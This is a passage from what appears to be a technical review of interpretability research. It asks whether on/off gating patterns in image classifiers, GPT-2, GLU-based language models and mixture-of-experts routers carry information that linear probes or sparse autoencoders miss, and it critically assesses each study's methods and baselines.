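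The sign-only prediction can differ from the network's only if the residual outweighs the sign-only lead of the winning class over some competitor. The study defines a score Z for each image, which is the size of this lead divided by the typical size of the residual, taking the competitor with the smallest ratio. With C classes, it proves that

disagreement rate ≤ (C − 1) · average of 1/Z²

With ten classes, the bound says nothing if Z is 3 on every image, and gives 9% if Z is 10.

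Width can raise Z because the sign-only contributions of many units add up if they tend to favour the same class, while their magnitude deviations partly cancel. If the deviations are nearly uncorrelated, the lead grows as the width d and the residual as √d, so Z grows as √d. Depth matters because the units of a shallow network do not favour the right class consistently enough. With one hidden layer, Z stayed below 0.23 even at a width of 4,096. In SiLU networks with 6 to 12 layers, Z typically ranged from about 4 to 10.

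The measured results were better than the bound. On SVHN, the sign-only classifier agreed with a one-layer network on fewer than 35% of images, but it agreed with networks of at least six layers and 64 units per layer on more than 90%.

This result may be consistent with the 32 points that SiLU feedforward networks lost when the study randomised their magnitudes. Much of that loss may come from erasing each unit's average magnitudes for open and closed gates, rather than from losing how strongly the unit responded to the particular image. SiLU units usually have much smaller magnitudes when their gate is closed than when it is open. The sign-only classifier keeps these averages and uses them in its logit, whereas the random magnitudes are equally large on average in both states.

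The theory explains little about the networks that performed best with random magnitudes. In tanh networks, Z was about 0.5, because positive and negative outputs have nearly equal average magnitudes and their contributions tend to cancel. Z can also be low in residual networks, because skip connections make the last layer's magnitudes harder to predict from the signs. For both types of network, the paper relies on the interventions instead.

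### What a linear probe would find

The logits of these classifiers are a linear function of the final vector, like a language model's token scores. A linear probe can therefore read the class information in that vector, whether it comes from signs, magnitudes or both.

The same is true if the probe sees only the signs. Write Gⱼ = 1 when unit j is positive and 0 otherwise. The product Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) then has only two possible values, so the sign-only logit becomes

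Σⱼ w_cj (μⱼ(+) + μⱼ(−)) Gⱼ + constant

The sign-only classifier in *The Sign Code* is a linear probe on the gates, so its agreement with the network shows that a linear readout of the gates is enough. The magnitude test leads to the same conclusion for the residual networks, because their own linear output layer still classified 93 to 95% of images correctly from clean signs and random magnitudes. He et al. showed this more directly by fitting logistic regression to gating patterns.

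An earlier layer could still hold class information that a linear probe can't use, since the network has not finished computing the class there. But early-layer patterns were also the least useful in these experiments. He and colleagues found that first-layer patterns predicted the class poorly with both logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Neither *The Sign Code* nor Srivastava and colleagues ran their nearest-neighbour tests on early layers of the CIFAR networks.

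None of these studies looked for a property that a nonlinear method can read from a layer's gates but a linear probe can't read from the layer's activations. They tested only the class label, the one property that the networks were trained to make linearly readable. They also didn't train sparse autoencoders, so they don't show whether one would preserve the signs.

*The Sign Code* also tested only image classification, on MNIST, SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, and it leaves larger models, regression and language modelling to future work. Even its SiLU networks differ from the SwiGLU layers in language models, where the sign of an activation depends on an up branch as well as a gate branch. Finding out whether language models depend on gates in the same way requires separate tests, such as binarising neurons in GPT-2.

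## Measurements of gating in the MLP layers of language models

Most language models have soft gates, so their units count as on or off only once a researcher chooses a threshold. Researchers have found that units fire together in clearly structured ways, but also that the results depend heavily on the threshold and that units below it can still affect the output.

### Usually-on neurons in GPT-2 Small

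In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, and looked for places where an MLP did something a linear map could not. Each of the model's 12 layers has an MLP with 3,072 GELU units and no up branch.

For each layer, Balogh recorded the MLP's input x and output y at every token, then found the matrix W and vector b that brought Wx + b closest to y on average. The remainder is the nonlinear part of the output:

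δ = y − (Wx + b)

The length of δ measures how nonlinear the MLP's response to a token is. Because this is an absolute length, a token with a very large output can score high even if the linear fit captures most of that output.

Balogh counted a unit as on when its GELU output exceeded 0.1, and searched for units whose firing rates differed most between the 25% of tokens with the shortest δ (nearly linear) and the 5% with the longest (highly nonlinear). In layer 11, the last layer, seven units were on for 75 to 99% of the nearly linear tokens but only 16 to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123, by contrast, was on for 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones.

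The table groups tokens by how many of the seven usually-on units were on. The last column shows how much the model's perplexity rose when Balogh deleted the layer's entire MLP output at those tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a higher value means worse predictions.

| Usually-on units that are on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Average length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
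|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Balogh concludes that the layer has two regimes. When the seven units are all active, the MLP does little beyond what a linear map could do. When they are inactive, neuron 2123 activates and the full nonlinear computation matters. Balogh describes this as binary routing of continuous signals.

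The deletion test shows that the MLP matters more at some tokens than at others, and that eight on/off states indicate which tokens those are. It doesn't separate gates from magnitudes, which the sign and magnitude tests on image classifiers tried to do. The MLP's output is nearly three times as long in the top row as in the bottom one, so deleting it there makes a bigger change to the residual stream. Deletion also removes the linear part of the output along with δ. Replacing the output with Wx + b would have isolated the effect of the nonlinear part.

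Silencing neuron 2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every row, and forcing it on when the seven units agreed had no measurable effect. The neuron therefore indicates what the rest of the layer is doing but doesn't control it.

### How exclusive the neurons are

Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven usually-on units, and calls this a hard if/else rule. The measure is

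exclusivity = 1 − P(both on) / P(at least one on)

Exclusivity is high for almost any pair in which one unit rarely fires. Neuron 2123 is on for 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, for 78.3%. If they fired independently, both would be on for 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.8% of tokens, and at least one for 11.3 + 78.3 − 8.8 = 80.8%. Their exclusivity would then be 1 − 8.8/80.8, or about 89%, compared with the observed 95.7%.

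Neuron 2 is on less often when neuron 2123 is on, but the two don't follow a true if/else rule, under which they would never both be on for the same token. According to Balogh's counts, neuron 2 is on for about 32% of the tokens where neuron 2123 is on, compared with 84% of the rest.

Balogh compared the eight units with 1,000 random sets, each made of seven often-active units and one rarely active one. Exclusivity was higher in 220 of the random sets than in the real one. The gradient in the table is much more unusual. Neuron 2123's firing rate differs by 94.3 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while the largest difference in any random set was 53.5.

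Some of this advantage probably comes from how Balogh chose the units. The search picked seven units that turn off at highly nonlinear tokens and one that turns on, so they were bound to be related to one another. The random sets matched them only in approximate firing rate. Balogh also found no gradient in an untrained copy of the model, but tested the same unit numbers there without searching that copy for its own candidates.

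The result holds up better when the threshold changes. Balogh repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0, and at every threshold neuron 2123 fired less often as more of the seven "usually-on" units came on. But at a threshold of 1.0 those seven units were on for only 23% of tokens on average, and the gradient shrank from 96 percentage points to 23. Exclusivity rose from 94.1% to 99.3%, largely because the units fired less. It would have risen from about 87% to 95% even if the units had fired independently at the average rates for each threshold.

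### Patterns for grammatical classes

Balogh also looked at tokens of middling nonlinearity, between the 50th and 70th percentiles. This time the search picked the eight units whose firing rates differed most between these tokens and the nearly linear ones, which gives 256 possible on/off patterns. Several patterns were far more common among the middling tokens:

- With only neuron 2821 on, the pattern was 41.1 times as common. Typical tokens were "a", "and", "is" and "the".
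- With neurons 2821 and 1829 on, it was 17.8 times as common, and typical tokens included "was" and "his".
- With neurons 2821 and 2600 on, it was 13.9 times as common, and typical tokens included "he", "she" and "it".

Balogh describes the MLP as a soft part-of-speech tagger, but assigned the grammatical labels by looking at examples and didn't check them against an actual tagger. The groups also overlap, with "had" listed for both the first and last patterns and "the" for the first two. Researchers often train linear probes to find grammatical classes like these, but Balogh didn't train one for comparison.

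### On/off states against magnitudes

The study's central comparison measures how much information is lost when each activation is reduced to on or off. Balogh trained logistic regressions on the eight units used for the grammatical patterns to predict whether a token was among the 25% with the longest δ. Accuracy was 79.2% with on/off values and 78.8% with the full activations. Balogh concludes that the on/off values lose essentially nothing.

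However, always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. The two predictors beat this baseline by only 4.2 and 3.8 percentage points, so there was little information to lose in either case. A small decision tree using on/off values did slightly better, with 80.7% accuracy against a baseline of 74.7%.

The on/off values are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information. Their slightly higher score may be due to chance, or it may be because a logistic regression can't threshold each activation itself and so can't use all the information the activations contain.

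Magnitudes clearly helped to predict a different target, the length of the MLP's output. In Balogh's linear regressions, the eight units' activations gave an R² of 0.36 and their on/off values gave 0.22, so reducing the activations to on/off values lost almost 40% of the explained variance.

The logistic regression on the full activations is an ordinary linear probe of eight hidden units. It predicted nonlinearity almost exactly as well as the regression on the on/off values. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that a linear probe on activations misses information carried by the on/off states of the same units.

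### Polynomials that fail to fit

Balogh's other argument for switching is that the nonlinear part of the output, δ, isn't smooth. Balogh reduced the MLP's inputs to their 50 main directions of variation and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to δ, using the 10% of tokens where δ was longest. On held-out tokens, R² was at most 0.06 in layer 9 and 0.26 in layer 11. The paper's abstract gives 0.06 as the maximum for "highly nonlinear layers", but layer 11 is the most nonlinear layer by the paper's own measure.

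Fitting a separate polynomial to each group of tokens also failed. Balogh grouped the layer 9 tokens with five clustering methods, and the best fit in any group had an R² of 0.021. The one success was for paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic polynomial reached an R² of 0.45.

These failures are weak evidence of on/off switching. Balogh used 100,000 tokens for these fits, so the top tenth contains only 10,000, while a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms. Such a fit may fail because it has too little data. Low-degree polynomials can also approximate some smooth functions poorly, and a sum of thousands of GELU curves with different directions and offsets may well be one of those functions.

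### Other layers and larger models

Balogh found a version of layer 11's arrangement in only four other layers (0, 7, 8 and 10), with one to three usually-on units instead of seven. Layer 9 has a unit like neuron 2123 but no clear group opposing it. In layers 1 to 3, a single unit takes part in most of the enriched patterns, and layers 4 to 6 show neither kind of structure.

It also didn't recur in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In Medium's layer 11, neuron 2123 was on for about 2% of tokens regardless of how many of the other seven were on, and the length of the MLP's output barely changed. Large's last layer had a much weaker gradient. But Balogh tested the same unit numbers in all three models, and these numbers don't correspond across models, so the test would have missed a similar group elsewhere in the larger models. Balogh leaves that search to later work, and suggests that small MLPs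 may switch sharply because they lack the capacity for anything smoother.

### What co-firing can show

Statistics like these can show that units depend on one another in ways their separate firing rates don't explain, but not that a probe or an SAE on the same layer would have missed this dependence. Balogh trained no SAE and ran no probes other than the regressions on eight units.

A linear classifier on the layer's input can recover each of Balogh's on/off states exactly, as it can for a ReLU gate, except that the boundary is at a pre-activation of about 0.18 instead of zero. A linear regression on the gates can also recover the number of usually-on units that are on.

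Balogh argues that an SAE might label neuron 2123 as a detector of ambiguous syntax but wouldn't reveal its relation to the other seven neurons. Labeling units one at a time does miss such relations, whether the units are latents or neurons. Balogh found the relation by counting how often neurons fired together, and a researcher could do the same with latents. The argument therefore doesn't show that the SAE's dictionary has lost the information.

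### Six kinds of gated neuron

Each MLP unit in GPT-2 reads one direction from the residual stream, while a unit in a GLU layer reads two, one for the gate branch and one for the up branch, and writes to a third. In their 2025 paper on gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze sort units by how these three weight vectors align. They treat two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5, opposed if it is below −0.5, and unrelated otherwise. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.5 is far above chance.

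The sign of the cosine between gate and output weights doesn't affect a unit's class, because on its own that sign is a convention, like the sign of the unit's activation. The table shows the six classes and their shares of the 352,256 MLP units in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Class | Up and output weights | Gate and output weights | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
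| Enrichment | aligned | aligned or opposed | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned | unrelated | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposed | aligned or opposed | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned or opposed | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron reduces the direction it detects. The conditional versions do this only when the gate branch detects a different direction. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only if the model predicts a verb next. A proportional change neuron writes along the direction its gate detects, by an amount that the up branch sets. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction unrelated to either direction it reads.

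The mix of neuron types changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the units write along a direction they read, rising to as much as half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these units are conditional enrichment neurons. The few that remain in the last layers are more often proportional change or depletion neurons. In all 12 SwiGLU and GeGLU models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median cosine between up and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Earlier work on GPT-2, whose GELU units have no up branch, found depletion neurons mostly in early layers instead, so findings about such units may not carry over to gated ones.

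In most units the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular, yet the two branches often respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, if the gate weights are (1, 0), the up weights are (0, 1) and the concept lies along (1, 1), both weight vectors have a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. A unit with (1, 0) for both would respond strongly to half of all directions, while this one gives a strong positive response only where both coordinates are positive. A linear probe can only approximate this wedge-shaped region.

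The classes describe a unit's function based only on its weights, so measuring how often its gate opens requires running the model on text.

#### How often each sign occurs

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, later recorded the signs of both branches for every MLP unit in OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens. The more closely a unit's up and output weights aligned, the less often its gate value was positive, and this link was strong. Depletion neurons therefore tend to have positive gate values more often than enrichment neurons.

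One depletion neuron in the last layer shows why the signs of the gate and up values matter. Its output weights point toward "again" as the next token. In 67.7% of cases, its gate value was positive and its up value negative, which made "again" less likely. Both values were negative in 17.3% of cases, which made "again" more likely. The strongest of these activations typically occurred where "again" was a plausible next token, such as after "once". If we count a neuron as on only when its gate value is positive, we would count this one as off in the cases that are easiest to interpret.

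### How often GLU gates are near zero

SiLU and GELU outputs are almost never exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) compares a SwiGLU branch with a branch that squares the output of a ReLU. In the squared-ReLU branch, 85.7% of the values were exactly zero, compared with about one in 85 million in the SwiGLU branch.

Changing the activation function can restore the zeros. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with SiLU and then fine-tuned with ReLU, had about 80% zero activations, but this simple switch made the model worse. Many rows of the layer's first weight matrix were also close to zero, so some units may barely respond to any input.

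When there are no exact zeros to count, researchers can measure how many small values can be removed with little increase in loss. In the partial-gating paper, pruning half of the SwiGLU channels by magnitude raised the loss by only 0.0036, from 2.637. Pruning 80% raised it by 0.069. The loss curve steepens gradually, so it doesn't show a single natural boundary between on and off.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues applied a similar test to three families of models in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). Their rule keeps the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total and sets the rest to zero. If a vector has entries 5, 3, 1 and 1, the rule keeps two of them at p = 0.8 and all four at p = 0.95. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original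 accuracy. The table gives critical sparsity as a percentage for four of their models.

| Model | Gate branch after its activation function | Up branch | Product of the two | MLP input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.8 | 33.0 | 50.2 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.0 | 42.0 | 74.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 30.5 | 51.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | 43.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

The models usually tolerated fewer zeros in the gate branch than in the MLP's input, whose values no activation function has shrunk. This is evidence against the gate branch working like a set of switches, because most of its small values should then be dispensable. The models tolerated the most zeros in the product of the two branches. Across all 13 pretrained models, critical sparsity ranged from 17 to 53% for the gate branch and from 44 to 74% for the product.

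The result also depends on the model and the task. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, and instruction tuning raised the tolerated share in Gemma 3 27B's gate branch from 53 to 68%. Keeping a fixed number of entries gave almost the same trade-off as keeping a fixed fraction of the total, but keeping every entry above a fraction of the largest one sometimes did worse. Szatkowski and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold on one dataset and relying on it elsewhere.

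#### A few strongly open gates

A small fraction of gate values can account for about half of a GLU layer's gated output. In the two small SwiGLU models of *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, with 9 and 30 million parameters, only 2.7% and 5.0% of gate pre-activations, respectively, exceeded about 0.88, but they accounted for 49% and 55% of the squared size of the gated product. A threshold at zero would group these values with many barely positive ones that contribute little.

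The same paper comes close to testing whether the loss depends more on such a gate being open or on how far it is open. Removing the large positive gate values raised the loss by 0.40 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. Capping them, which keeps the units on but limits how strongly they fire, raised it by only 0.03 and 0.12. Removal thus raised the loss about 13 times as much as capping in the smaller model and 8 times as much in the larger one. Capping leaves smaller gate values and the whole up branch unchanged, so the capped models still had plenty of magnitude information.

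### Gates that are closed but not silent

SiLU outputs fall to about −0.28 when the gate value is near −1.3, then return toward zero as the gate value becomes more negative. The up branch can multiply these negative outputs by a large number. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on these outputs by setting negative gate values to zero, as a ReLU would, and leaving positive ones unchanged.

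Changing the 2% of units in each layer whose pre-activations deviated most from a normal distribution was enough to double the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen3 8B required changing 5%. Changing the same number of random units had a much smaller effect.

The damage was mainly to grammar. Kong and colleagues gave the models pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. Changing the top 1% of units greatly reduced accuracy. Raising perplexity by the same amount with the most normally distributed units required changing between a fifth and a half of each layer, but left grammatical accuracy largely intact. In Llama, that broader change did more harm on tests of science, common sense and reading, raising the error rate by about 11 points on average, compared with 4 for the top 1%.

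A GELU unit can separate similar inputs even when its pre-activations for both are negative. Kong and colleagues examined one such unit in Pythia 1.4B, looking for pairs of similar inputs that it mapped far apart, such as "for" and "the" in particular contexts. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. Often one was so low that the GELU output was almost zero, while the other was close enough to zero to give a clearly negative output.

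A gating pattern based on the sign of the pre-activation records both members of such a pair as off. A pattern with a lower threshold might separate them, but the right threshold could differ from unit to unit. For these units, the activation vector that probes and SAEs read contains a difference that the on/off pattern misses.

### Gates as selectors, before and after training

*SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) tested how well the gate branch alone identifies the units that matter. For each token, the method kept a fixed number of units in each SwiGLU layer, chosen by the absolute value of either SiLU(g) or u, and dropped the rest. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a large absolute value of SiLU(g) nearly always means a strongly open gate.

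In models that had not been trained to work with units dropped, the up branch was better than the gate branch for choosing which units to drop. When Yin and Li dropped 85% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy across eight reasoning tasks was 9.8 points higher if they chose by the up branch. A unit with a small gate value can still matter if its up value is large, as with unit D in the first section's table of invented units.

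Training the models with the selection in place changed the order. With 75% of units dropped, the two methods performed equally well. With 85% dropped, the gate branch overtook the up branch after about 2.5 billion tokens and led by 1.5 points after 10 billion. After about 30 billion tokens of training, gate-based selection could drop 75 to 85% of the units per token in Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at a loss of only 0.2 to 2.7 points of accuracy. Gate values can therefore determine which units a SwiGLU layer uses, but ordinary training doesn't make them do so reliably.

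## Tests that use activation regions and expert routing as the representation

Several groups have treated a whole gating pattern as a feature vector and tested what it predicts. Early studies used the gates of ordinary units, and later ones used the routing choices of mixture-of-experts models, which contain explicit switches. These patterns predict a great deal, but it is less clear that they predict anything a linear probe on the same layers would miss, because most of the studies compared them with something other than such a probe.

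### The polytope proposal

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed describing networks in terms of activation regions as well as directions. In a ReLU network, each region is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) whose inputs all share a gating pattern, so the network applies the same affine map to each of them. Black and colleagues label each region with a "spline code", which lists the on/off states of all the gates in a chosen run of layers. The code identifies a region in the input space of the first of these layers and, like path features, records which units the signal passes through.

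Two regions that share a boundary differ in a single gate, so the network usually transforms inputs on either side similarly. Black and colleagues therefore expect the number of gates that differ between two inputs' codes, called the Hamming distance, to indicate roughly how differently the network transforms those inputs. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

Black and colleagues' main argument against relying on directions alone is that scaling an activation vector can change the direction of a later layer's output. If a feature is a direction, doubling the vector should make its features stronger without changing what they are. Suppose two later units compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 4) and ReLU(h₁ − h₂). For h = (2, 1), they output (0, 1). For the doubled vector (4, 2), the first unit turns on and they output (2, 2), which points in a different direction. Without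 the bias of −4, the outputs would have been (3, 1) and (6, 2), which point in the same direction. Black and colleagues saw this effect in the image classifier InceptionV1, which classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up its hidden activations.

A spline code discards the exact magnitudes but still limits them. In the example, the code (0, 1) implies that h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4 and h₁ > h₂. With thousands of gates, these constraints can confine the activation vector to a small region. Black and colleagues say this is why codes can group similar inputs without the magnitudes.

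#### Three predictions

Black and colleagues predicted that a direction with several unrelated meanings would pass through several regions, each with a single meaning. They first clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and found that most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes of GPT-2 Small by Hamming distance also produced meaningful clusters. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different terms for patients in medical trials.

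Black and colleagues then used non-negative matrix factorisation to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, and checked which code clusters lay along each one. Most of the directions had a single meaning, whereas under a strong version of the polytope view even these would change meaning with magnitude. The researchers conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

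They also predicted that region boundaries would be denser between inputs with different meanings. To test this, they took pairs of images and divided the Hamming distance between their codes by the ordinary distance between their activation vectors. Pairs from different classes had more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. The result fits the polytope view, but it isn't evidence against the view that features are directions, because a trained classifier has to separate its classes in some way.

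The last prediction was that scaling an activation vector would change the predicted class where the vector crossed a dense band of boundaries. This was only partly right. When Black and colleagues shrank the vector toward zero, they found a dense band about halfway to the origin. Untrained networks had no such band. When they enlarged the vector, the class often changed in places with few boundaries. Boundaries therefore seemed to mark how small an activation can get before its direction changes meaning, but not how large it can get.

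Black and colleagues are unsure whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Directions that hold everywhere are much easier to work with than directions that hold only within a region, and clustering puts each input in exactly one group, whereas an SAE can describe it with several features. They suggest looking for a sparse dictionary of spline codes instead of clustering them. They didn't measure whether codes grouped inputs better than activations did, so their clusters show that codes carry meaning but not that activations lack that meaning.

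### Directions between the nonlinearities

Neel Nanda, who later worked on the Othello probes, gave the main reply in the online discussion of the proposal. Nanda argued that the directions view doesn't require the network to be linear. Researchers can interpret directions at the points between nonlinear steps, and each nonlinear step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. A linear map alone could never create a new meaningful direction. How each nonlinear step does this has to be explained separately, and Nanda cited a small network trained on modular addition as a case where this had worked.

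Nanda also observed that every ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of polytopes is no evidence that they are useful units for interpretation. This objection is partly answered by Black and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks, where the differences in boundary density appeared only after training. But that result shows only that training moves the boundaries, which it must do for the network to learn anything nonlinear.

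The discussion also covered whether the clusters tested the claim about directions. It is unsurprising that a model places similar inputs close together in the full activation space. It would be more surprising if a single direction passed through several clusters with clearly different meanings. Sharkey replied that the GPT-2 clusters used all 3,072 units of the MLP's hidden layer, so they bear on whether similar inputs sit close together. The experiment with 64 directions came closer to testing whether a single direction has several meanings, and most of those directions had a single meaning.

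#### What normalisation removes

The argument from scale is weaker for transformers, because each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it. Nanda argued that this should push a model toward meaningful directions. The normalising factor depends on everything in the stream, so a feature that relied on a particular magnitude would be hard to control. Black's co-authors agreed this was reasonable, and added that the two views nearly coincide if all the boundaries pass through the origin, because each region is then a cone and scaling a vector keeps it in its region.

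A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, develops this point. LayerNorm maps a vector and any positive multiple of it to practically the same point, so GPT-2's MLP can't respond differently to the two. A reader objected that this applies only when the residual stream contains a single direction.

Normalisation removes the stream's overall scale, but changing the strength of one feature relative to the others can still flip gates. Suppose the stream is (1, 1), where each coordinate is the strength of one feature, and a unit without a bias has weights (1, −2). The weighted sum is −1, so the unit is off. If the first feature becomes three times as strong, the stream is (3, 1), the sum is 1 and the unit turns on. Dividing either vector by its length doesn't change the sign of its weighted sum.

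### Spline features and toxicity detection

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, which first appeared in 2023, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) used activation regions to detect toxic text. They summarised each MLP layer's gates in seven numbers and trained classifiers on them. The models they studied, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, use SwiGLU layers without biases, and the features come from the gate branch alone.

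Each unit's gate boundary is the flat surface where its pre-activation is zero. For a token with normalised input x, the distance to the nearest boundary in the layer is

dist(x) = minₖ |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖

where wₖ is the gate weight vector of unit k and gₖ = wₖ·x. For x = (2, −1) and three units with gate weights (3, 4), (0, −2) and (−1, 1), the pre-activations are 2, 2 and −3. Dividing their absolute values by the lengths of the weight vectors gives distances of 0.4, 1 and 2.1. The nearest boundary is 0.4 away, and two of the three gates are open.

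Balestriero and colleagues computed the share of open gates and the nearest distance for every token in a text, at each layer. For each layer, they then took the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the share over the tokens, and the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the distance. These seven features per layer give 224 features for each text in a model with 32 layers.

These features are a very coarse summary of the gating pattern. The share of open gates doesn't show which ones are open, so two tokens with opposite patterns would get the same value if each had half its gates open. The distance measures how far the pre-activations are from zero, which isn't part of the pattern.

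#### The scores and the baselines

Balestriero and colleagues scored the classifiers by ROC-AUC, the percent probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic example above a random clean one. On a dataset they assembled, a linear classifier on all 224 features scored 99.2 with Llama 2 7B and 98.5 with Mistral 7B. A random forest that used only the first three layers scored about 94 with either model. Six ready-made toxicity detectors scored between 65 and 82.

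The comparison favoured the new features in two ways. The ready-made detectors were small models that other groups had trained on other data, while Balestriero and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same mixture of texts they used for the test. They also made many of the toxic examples by inserting a toxic sentence at a random point in an ordinary document, so a classifier might have learned to detect any out-of-place sentence, toxic or not. Inserting harmless sentences into the clean documents would have tested this.

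An appendix table gives much lower scores for a version of the task whose non-toxic comments came from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments that also supplied toxic examples. A linear classifier scored 89.8 with Llama 2 and 88.1 with Mistral. The same features could be used to identify almost perfectly which of seven sources a text came from, so the higher scores may partly reflect differences between sources. On the original Jigsaw competition, the features did better than the winning entry (99.9 against 98.9), but that result used gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear classifier.

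The models and detectors in these tests are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about toxicity detection today. Balestriero and colleagues also didn't train a linear classifier on the hidden states of the same models, so the tests don't show whether probes miss information carried by gating patterns. More recent work on gating patterns as representations has used mixture-of-experts models.

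### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MoE layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, in place of a single MLP. A small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. It multiplies the normalised hidden state h by a matrix R with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

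gᵢ = exp(rᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ·h)

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs in proportion to those weights. Some models compute the weights slightly differently.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with k = 2 the layer runs the first two. The list of chosen experts is an on/off pattern, but the list of weights also shows how much weight the router gives each expert, including those it doesn't run.

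The scores are a linear function of h, so the hidden state at a layer always determines that layer's routing. A linear classifier with one output per expert can reproduce the top choice exactly by using R as its weights. A yes/no linear probe for one expert has only one flat boundary, so it usually can't identify exactly when that expert ranks first. The expert's score must exceed every other expert's score, and each comparison adds a flat boundary, so the inputs for which it ranks first form a wedge or a cone.

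### Routing weights as embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, so that similar texts get similar vectors. *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free* (Li and Zhou, 2024) compares embeddings built from routing weights with the usual choice, the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. The routing embedding joins the last token's routing weights from every layer. DeepSeekMoE-16B has 28 layers with 64 experts each, so its routing embedding has 1,792 numbers.

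Li and Zhou argue that the two embeddings are complementary. Clusterings of texts based on each embedding had a normalised mutual information of only 0.29, where 1 means identical, and 45.54% of the texts fell in matching clusters. Li and Zhou also combined the embeddings in two ways, by joining the vectors and by adding the two similarity scores for each pair of texts with an adjustable weight. Combining them improved the results on 20 datasets covering six kinds of task.

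The table shows average scores across the six tasks. In the rows marked "yes", Li and Zhou prompted the model to sum up the sentence in one word.

| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Joined vectors | Sum of similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | no | 35.36 | 35.91 | 40.03 | 43.30 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | no | 35.18 | 29.46 | 39.35 | 42.25 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | no | 36.26 | 38.10 | 41.03 | 42.69 |
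| DeepSeekMoE-16B | yes | 42.30 | 44.01 | 50.42 | 53.28 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | yes | 51.67 | 42.07 | 51.43 | 55.04 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | yes | 53.72 | 42.38 | 52.73 | 55.16 |

Adding the similarities always gave the best average, but the gain was smaller where the hidden state already worked well. For OLMoE, the prompt alone raised the hidden-state score by more than 17 points, and the routing weights then added only 1.4. With the prompt, joining the vectors did slightly worse than using the hidden state alone for both Qwen and OLMoE.

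#### Is the information complementary?

The cluster agreement of 0.29 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and Zhou don't report how well two hidden-state embeddings, for example from different layers or prompts, agree with each other.

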